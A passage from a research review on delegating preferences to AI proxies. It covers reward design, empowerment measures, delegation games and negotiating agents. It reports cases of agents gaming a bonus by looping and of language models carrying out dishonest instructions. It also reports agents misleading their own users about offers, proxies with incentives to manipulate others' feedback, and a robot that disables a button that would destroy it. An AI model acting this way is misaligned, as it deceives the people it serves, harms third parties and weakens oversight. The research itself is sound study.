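| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 | 195.6 ± 23.5 |

The bonus cut the average score by more than half in Pipeline and by 39 percent in the other kitchen. The results also varied much more between runs. Sheng and Paleja report that some teams passed items back and forth to collect the bonus without cooking, while others largely ignored it.

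*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar trap in theory. If an agent gets even a small reward for an intermediate step, it may earn the most reward on average by staying at that step forever. Reaching the real goal earns much more at once, but the agent then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, which brings its average below what it would earn by staying.

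A cook gets the influence reward in the last column for actions that make a teammate more likely to soon change the kitchen's state substantially. Many kinds of follow-up action count, such as putting an ingredient in a pot, so the cooks gain less from repeating a single event.

Nobody in this test had asked for handoffs, but a person who likes close teamwork might. If a designer turned that wish into the same bonus, the two cooks could repeatedly pass an onion back and forth. A potential-based bonus would remove the incentive to do this, but it can't represent a preference for teamwork that lowers the score. The designer could instead reward only handoffs that end in a delivered soup, but would have to foresee the loop or watch the cooks and correct the reward afterwards.

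### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* assumes from the start that the stated reward may be wrong. The program treats it as a clue to the reward the designer wanted, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour. It considers the situations the designer had in mind and asks which true rewards would have made the stated one a good choice there. By Bayes' rule,

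P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is large when the stated reward leads to behaviour that scores well under the true reward in those situations.

Suppose a household enters $40 as the value of avoiding an hour's delay, at a time when an hour's delay saves $25. Any figure above $25 would have led to the same schedule, so the entry fits a true value of $30 about as well as one of $60. Later, an hour's delay saves $50. A proxy that treats the $40 as exact will delay the machine by ten hours. A proxy that considers $30 and $60 equally likely will expect a ten-hour delay to either gain the household $200 or lose it $100. It will still delay the machine if it maximises the average, but not if it guards against the worst case. It could also ask the household, which now has a reason to think about the exact figure.

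This method needs a model of how people choose rewards, and the model may be wrong, since even the experts in Booth and colleagues' study often chose rewards that didn't suit the task. The program also needs information about which situations the household had in mind. And it can represent uncertainty only about features included in its candidate rewards, so if those cover delay but not noise, it can't infer that the household minds noise.

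Caution can also be expensive when several parties need to coordinate. If both proxies keep the usual time whenever they are unsure, the households keep paying a combined $1,000 when they could pay $800. The cautious choice is safe for each household only in the sense that it won't pay more than it already does.

### Rewarding people's power to choose

Another reply is to avoid individual preferences altogether and have the AI increase what people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't identify them reliably. Their AI considers a wide range of goals a person might have. For each goal g, it estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is

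W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices over a larger number of unreliable ones.

Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Opening the door gave the person access to more places, so the robot did not need to guess which one they wanted.

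Knowing less about the goal is a greater handicap in the two-choice game. If the person knows that the proxy will always match their move, they can bring about "both A" or "both B". If they know it will always play A, they can bring about "both A" or a mismatch. With each outcome counted as a possible goal, both proxies give the person 1 bit of power, while a proxy that plays at random gives them 0 bits. The measure therefore rewards the proxy for being predictable, but not for matching its partner, and it does not favour the convention the person prefers. In the household example, entering 20 instead of 30 would not affect the measure, because it uses neither number.

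The method still needs a model of how people act. If the AI offers a menu in which each option achieves a different goal, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β again measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 2, the best number is about six, but an AI that overestimates β as 3 will offer about 19, more than the person can handle well.

The later paper *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from a list of axioms and analyses further cases. A robot that expects people to give the wrong command 10 percent of the time asks for confirmation once before it acts, if the person is patient enough. It usually lets people pause it, but it often disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help.

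Heitzig and Potham expect, as one side effect, that the robot may mislead people about what others will do if correct beliefs about each other would lead them to a bad equilibrium. They suggest penalizing such false beliefs. They also suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives those more weight. That would let it respond to individual preferences, but it would also bring back the risk of inferring them wrongly.

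### When helping one person limits another

An AI that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 5-by-5 grids with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that moved boxes. They measured *empowerment*, or how much a person's actions reveal about the state of the world three steps later. It is high when different actions lead to different results and zero when they make no difference.

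The researchers trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither took the bystander into account. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
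|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowering assistant had less reason to do so, because its calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

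Some of the harm came from what the assistants failed to do. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant had no reason to move the box. In another layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of that goal.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, using 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. All the people in these experiments were simulated and followed fixed rules, whereas a real bystander might move the box, complain or learn to keep away from the assistant.

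Heitzig and Potham's robot would also count the bystander, and would give more weight to people with little power. Their grid-world test had only one person, so it doesn't show how well this works. The protection also depends on a number, ξ, that sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. In the 2025 paper ξ is 1, so the robot wouldn't take away someone's last choice between two options for any gain to one other person, but it could for gains to two others. For example, if three people have two options each, the robot would take away one person's choice to give each of the others more than four. To protect that last choice against any gains to ten others who also start with two options each, the designer would have to set ξ to about 3.5 or more.

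## Giving preferences to a proxy that deals with other people

The bystanders in those experiments had no assistant of their own. But even if everyone has a proxy that follows its principal's preferences exactly, all the principals can end up worse off than necessary, as the two households did when they paid $1,000. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this problem in general. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Their combined actions determine two sets of payoffs, one that the agents pursue and one that the principals receive.

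In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront.

| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

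Suppose each car's reward exactly matches its passenger's preferences. Each car scores more on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it and the passengers average 3. They would average 4 if one car took the beachfront. Better information about the passengers' preferences wouldn't help. The cars need a way to decide which one takes the slower road, such as a coin toss.

Now suppose the first passenger values the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2, but the car keeps its standard settings. Both cars take the autobahn again, and this passenger gets −1 after congestion. If the first car had the passenger's actual preferences, it would take the beachfront and both passengers would get 6. Specifying preferences correctly solves the whole problem here because the passengers want different roads.

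### Four measures and a bound

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures to separate these failures. Each has a maximum of 1.

| Measure | What it captures | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 for the ordinary passenger, about 0.16 for the sea lover |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best possible payoff, given what the others do | 1, because the autobahn is always the better choice |
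| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match the group's total payoff | Below 1, because each car wants the autobahn to itself |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the best possible average | 0 if both take the autobahn, 1 if they toss a coin |

To calculate individual alignment, they shift and rescale each set of payoffs so that units don't matter. If û is the principal's rescaled payoffs and u the agent's, then

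IA = 1 − ½‖û − u‖

where ‖û − u‖ is the distance between the two. Identical preferences give 1 and exactly opposite ones give 0. Every outcome counts, including those that never happen. A household that enters $40 for an hour's delay instead of $30 therefore has a proxy with less than perfect alignment, even if the schedule stays the same.

The main theorem limits the principals' *welfare loss*, which is the best average payoff they could have had minus the one they got:

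loss ≤ M + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

M grows as individual alignment falls, and is zero when every agent has its principal's preferences. Inside the brackets, w* is the agents' best possible average payoff and w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium. w_ε is the worst average payoff they could get if each made mistakes as large as its individual capability allows. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R is a remainder that covers differences in those units between agents.

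For the ordinary passengers, M and R are zero, r is 1, and the cars make no mistakes, so the bound is (1 − CC)(4 − 3). If both cars take the autobahn, CC is 0 and the bound is 1, which equals the passengers' loss. With a coin toss, CC is 1 and the loss is zero.

Similar preferences don't guarantee a good result either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. The players agree almost completely about which results are good, since both want high claims. But if both claim 100, one can get $101 by claiming 99 instead. The other then does better with 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both claim 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games the principals lose almost everything they could have gained, even though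 collective alignment approaches 1 and each agent serves its principal perfectly.

The remainder R matters when agents do cooperate. Suppose ten hours' delay would cost one household $300 in inconvenience and its neighbour $260. Moving the neighbour would cost less overall. But if the neighbour's proxy counts every dollar as two, proxies that minimise their combined costs will move the first household instead, and the pair's actual combined cost will be $800 rather than $760. The neighbour's proxy still has perfect individual alignment, because doubling all the numbers doesn't change what the neighbour prefers, only how much weight the neighbour gets.

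In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. They also found alignment easier to estimate from records of play, because estimating capability requires comparing what the agents did with better and worse results that may never have occurred.

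### Rules, examples and goals

The theory takes the principals' preferences as given, but what people ask a proxy to do depends on how they have to ask. Most of the evidence comes from agents that follow a prompt or a simple program, not from agents trained on an intrinsic reward or on language instructions, as in instructRL. The findings about how people express their wishes probably apply to trained proxies too, because the person's task is the same. A particular language model's response to a prompt is weaker evidence about how a trained policy would behave.

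*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of instructing a program. The 597 participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a program report for them. Of those who used the program, some wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

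| How people reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through rules | about 75% |
| Through example data | about 50% |
| Through a goal | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating more comfortable, because people never have to spell out the lie.

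The number of choices also differed, which makes the rates harder to compare. Only one of the dial's seven notches was fully honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time. Their choices weren't just random, though. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, compared with about a sixth if they had chosen randomly among the six dishonest notches.

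These methods resemble the ways of specifying a reward. The dial works like an altruism weight or λ, and the examples are like demonstrations, except that people picked them instead of producing them. The same person may therefore give a designer different answers when asked for a weight and when asked for examples, and it isn't obvious which answer is the true preference. Someone who reports honestly but sets the dial to profit may want the money, or may not have thought about what the program would do to get it.

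In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, a similar share to that found with rules. They didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but human agents carried out 42 percent of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 carried out 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out 26 percent and GPT-4 carried out 61 percent. The other models tested also mostly complied. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may comply at different rates. A human representative can refuse to act on a preference, and someone who switches to a machine may lose that check without noticing.

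### The same goal in different words

Principals who want the same thing can also get very different results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used car. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so a deal would create $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and earned more if their agents got better prices.

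*Agentic Interactions* reports that results varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people bargained directly, although they should have differed only by chance if the agents had simply pursued the stated goal. The text of the instructions explained 63 percent of the variation. Measured traits of the writers, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17 percent, even though the agents had no information about those traits. In notes on a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) adds that men and women got different results in both kinds of bargaining, but that the gap reversed when agents bargained.

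Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal "machine fluency". Lacking it is a separate problem from not knowing what one wants, since these participants knew exactly what they wanted. People could also differ in this skill when they write instructions for a reward or choose its features. A household that gets a bad schedule might have unusual preferences, or it might have described ordinary ones badly.

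People can also be wrong about which style of agent will serve them best. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse in a negotiation contest, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Across more than 180,000 negotiations from this contest, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that agents with a warm style reached more deals and got more value from them. The entrants chose their own prompts, so warm agents may have done better partly because better prompt writers were more likely to choose that style.

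An interview could help people who don't know what to write. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the language model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Their answers became the agents' prompts, and the employees then exchanged the real goods. But the choice of model can still matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) notes that the more capable agents in this trial bought for less and sold for more.

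In simulations of supply contracts, Liang and Xu gave models from three companies the same kind of prompt. When both sides used the same model, buyers got 40 percent of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. A principal who doesn't specify how to divide the gains may therefore be accepting the model's default.

### Advisor, coach or delegate

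A principal can avoid some of these problems by keeping the final decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An *advisor* suggested a move, a *coach* commented on the player's own plan, and a *delegate* made the move without asking. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

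Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained. In an earlier study, groups without AI reached 0.537. The table shows which kind of help people would choose for another game and how much having access to each kind changed the groups' gains.

| Help available | Would choose it again | Change in group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
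| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

The other 21 percent wanted no help. The delegate's effect has an uncorrected p-value of 0.033, which rises to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons. The gain for individual players was smaller and even less certain. The evidence that people preferred the kind of help that served them less well is therefore only suggestive.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", in which players with an advisor often changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious trades. But the AI-assisted trades that players accepted were about as common with the advisor as with the delegate, and about as valuable (3.20 and 3.29 points per trade). Trades that players proposed themselves differed more, averaging 2.68 points in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. The researchers think the delegate's offers improved trading for everyone. Players also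 chose which turns to hand over, so those they kept may have been easier. Players had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model used about ten of them, which left less time to consider its advice.

Some participants said they liked the advisor because they kept full control. The game paid them only for their trades, so its score leaves out the value they place on control. If they would give up some money to decide for themselves, choosing the advisor is not a mistake.

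### What happens during the conversation

A user can also answer the proxy's questions about their preferences while it negotiates. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight language models in seven bargaining games. In one version, the proxy read a full description of the user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other, it had to ask the user about them and get the user's approval for the deal. Another language model played the user.

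Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gains were largest in bargaining over a single price or sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Earnings did not change significantly in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can gain by finding out what the other values.

The agents also represented their users less accurately. The share that presented a flexible preference as fixed rose from 3 to 17 percent. One user called a target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". In 14 percent of games, agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. The rate ranged from 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

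When the user answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured their users in 9 percent of games. Checking the final payoff would not reveal this behaviour, because it was almost uncorrelated with earnings. Misleading users also makes their feedback less reliable. A user who is told that the other side offered $48 when it offered $52 may approve or reject the wrong deal, and a program that learns from that answer will learn the wrong preferences.

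Agents can also lose track of what they have agreed on. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of language models buy materials from a shared stock for their own private projects. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, neither earned anything. Before ordering, each model could send up to five messages. A single model with all the information could find the best joint plan in every scenario in the study, but pairs earned 63 percent of the best joint reward when their projects conflicted most, and 87 percent when both could fully succeed.

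Talking helped a lot, since pairs that couldn't talk earned 18 and 57 percent in the same situations. But some agents stuck to early proposals, split the materials equally when another division was better for the pair as a whole, or mixed up what they had promised several messages earlier. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, these pairs lacked collective capability. More detailed preferences would not have fixed that, because each agent already had an exact list of its projects and their values.

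### Giving a proxy preferences other than one's own

So far, the principals have tried to tell their proxies the truth, but sometimes they can do better by misstating their preferences. Suppose an hour's delay really costs each of two households $20. If both enter 20, each proxy does best to move by ten hours when the other stays, and we assume they take turns. If one household enters 40 instead, its proxy never moves, so the proxy of a neighbour that entered 20 has to move every day. The table shows each household's real average cost per day, with the first household's cost first.

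| | Neighbour enters 20 | Neighbour enters 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Household enters 20 | $350, $350 | $450, $250 |
| Household enters 40 | $250, $450 | $500, $500 |

A household saves $100 a day by exaggerating if its neighbour is honest, but loses $50 if the neighbour exaggerates too. Choosing what to enter is therefore a game, and it has two equilibria in which one household exaggerates and the other tells the truth. In both, the pair's total cost is $700, the same as when both are honest, so the exaggeration only moves money from one household to the other. If both exaggerate, the total rises to $1,000.

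Economists call this *strategic delegation*. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) analysed firms whose owners can reward managers for sales as well as profit. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a manager rewarded for sales produces more and the rival cuts back in response, so the owner can earn more than with a manager who tries only to maximise profit. If both owners do this, both firms produce more and earn less than if neither had. When firms compete on price, owners gain by pushing their managers towards higher prices and lower sales instead.

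An AI proxy makes this easy, because changing its preferences can be as simple as changing a number. One such number is patience. In a standard model of bargaining by alternating offers, which Rubinstein published in 1982, the party that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other party's. If both are 0.8, the first party gets 56 percent. If it sends a proxy with a discount factor of 0.95, it gets 83 percent. The parties agree immediately in this model, so the principal never has to wait as long as the proxy would be willing to.

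Liang and Xu found that patience settings also strongly affected language models, explaining 90 percent of the variation in how agents divided the gains in their experiments. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. The prompts told both agents how patient each side was, but in a real negotiation, the other party might not believe what it is told about the proxy's patience.

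The main limit on this tactic is that an entry of 40 helps the household only if its neighbour's proxy learns that the household's proxy won't move. If the neighbour expects the household to give in after a few expensive days, it may refuse to move as well.

A commitment can also help the whole group. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of six people who had to contribute to a shared target over ten rounds. If a group missed the target, there was a 90 percent chance that everyone in it would lose what they had left. Eight of the 12 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that chose agents to play for them and 7 of the 8 whose members customised their own agents. The researchers suggest that agents stopped people from abandoning a cooperative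 plan halfway through. With so few groups, though, the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Influencing someone else's feedback

A household can also gain if its neighbour's proxy has the wrong preferences. Suppose an hour's delay costs the neighbour $30, and the neighbour's proxy estimates this cost from the neighbour's ratings. If the neighbour begins to rate late starts slightly higher and the estimate falls below $25, the effect is the same as when a household enters 20 by mistake. The neighbour loses $50 a day and the first household saves $250. A proxy that minimises its own household's costs therefore has a reason to influence the neighbour's ratings, perhaps by sending a message about how quiet the evenings are, even if nobody asked it to.

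*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes this problem for assistance games with two people, each with an AI that has to learn their preferences. In its example, they want different mixes of two vaccines, and each tells their AI which type they prefer. One AI can poison the other person so that they give no feedback. That person's AI then has less information about which vaccine to make, so the first AI may get a result closer to what its own user wants.

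The post proposes that each AI assume everyone's preferences are similar. The other person's feedback is then evidence about what the AI's own principal wants, which gives the AI a reason not to manipulate it. But this works only while that information is worth more than what the AI could gain by manipulating the feedback, which is $250 a day in the household example. One commenter points out that the AI will eventually learn enough about its principal and can then start manipulating. Another notes that when there are many people to learn from, the AI can manipulate some of them and still learn from the rest. The assumption that preferences are similar may also be false, and the post includes no experiments.

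Even the possibility of manipulation makes behaviour harder to interpret. The post gives a proof that an observer can't learn anything about a person's preferences from their behaviour if a manipulator can make the person behave in any way and doesn't care which behaviour goes with which preferences. Real influence is weaker, so behaviour would usually still reveal something about preferences.

Strategic delegation causes a similar problem for inverse reward design. The method would take an entry of 40 as a sign that the true figure is above $25, but a household whose true figure is $20 might enter the same number to make its neighbour move. The program could learn more from days when the neighbour is away and power is cheaper at night. On those days the household has nobody to bargain with, so an exaggerated figure would only make it miss savings it wants.
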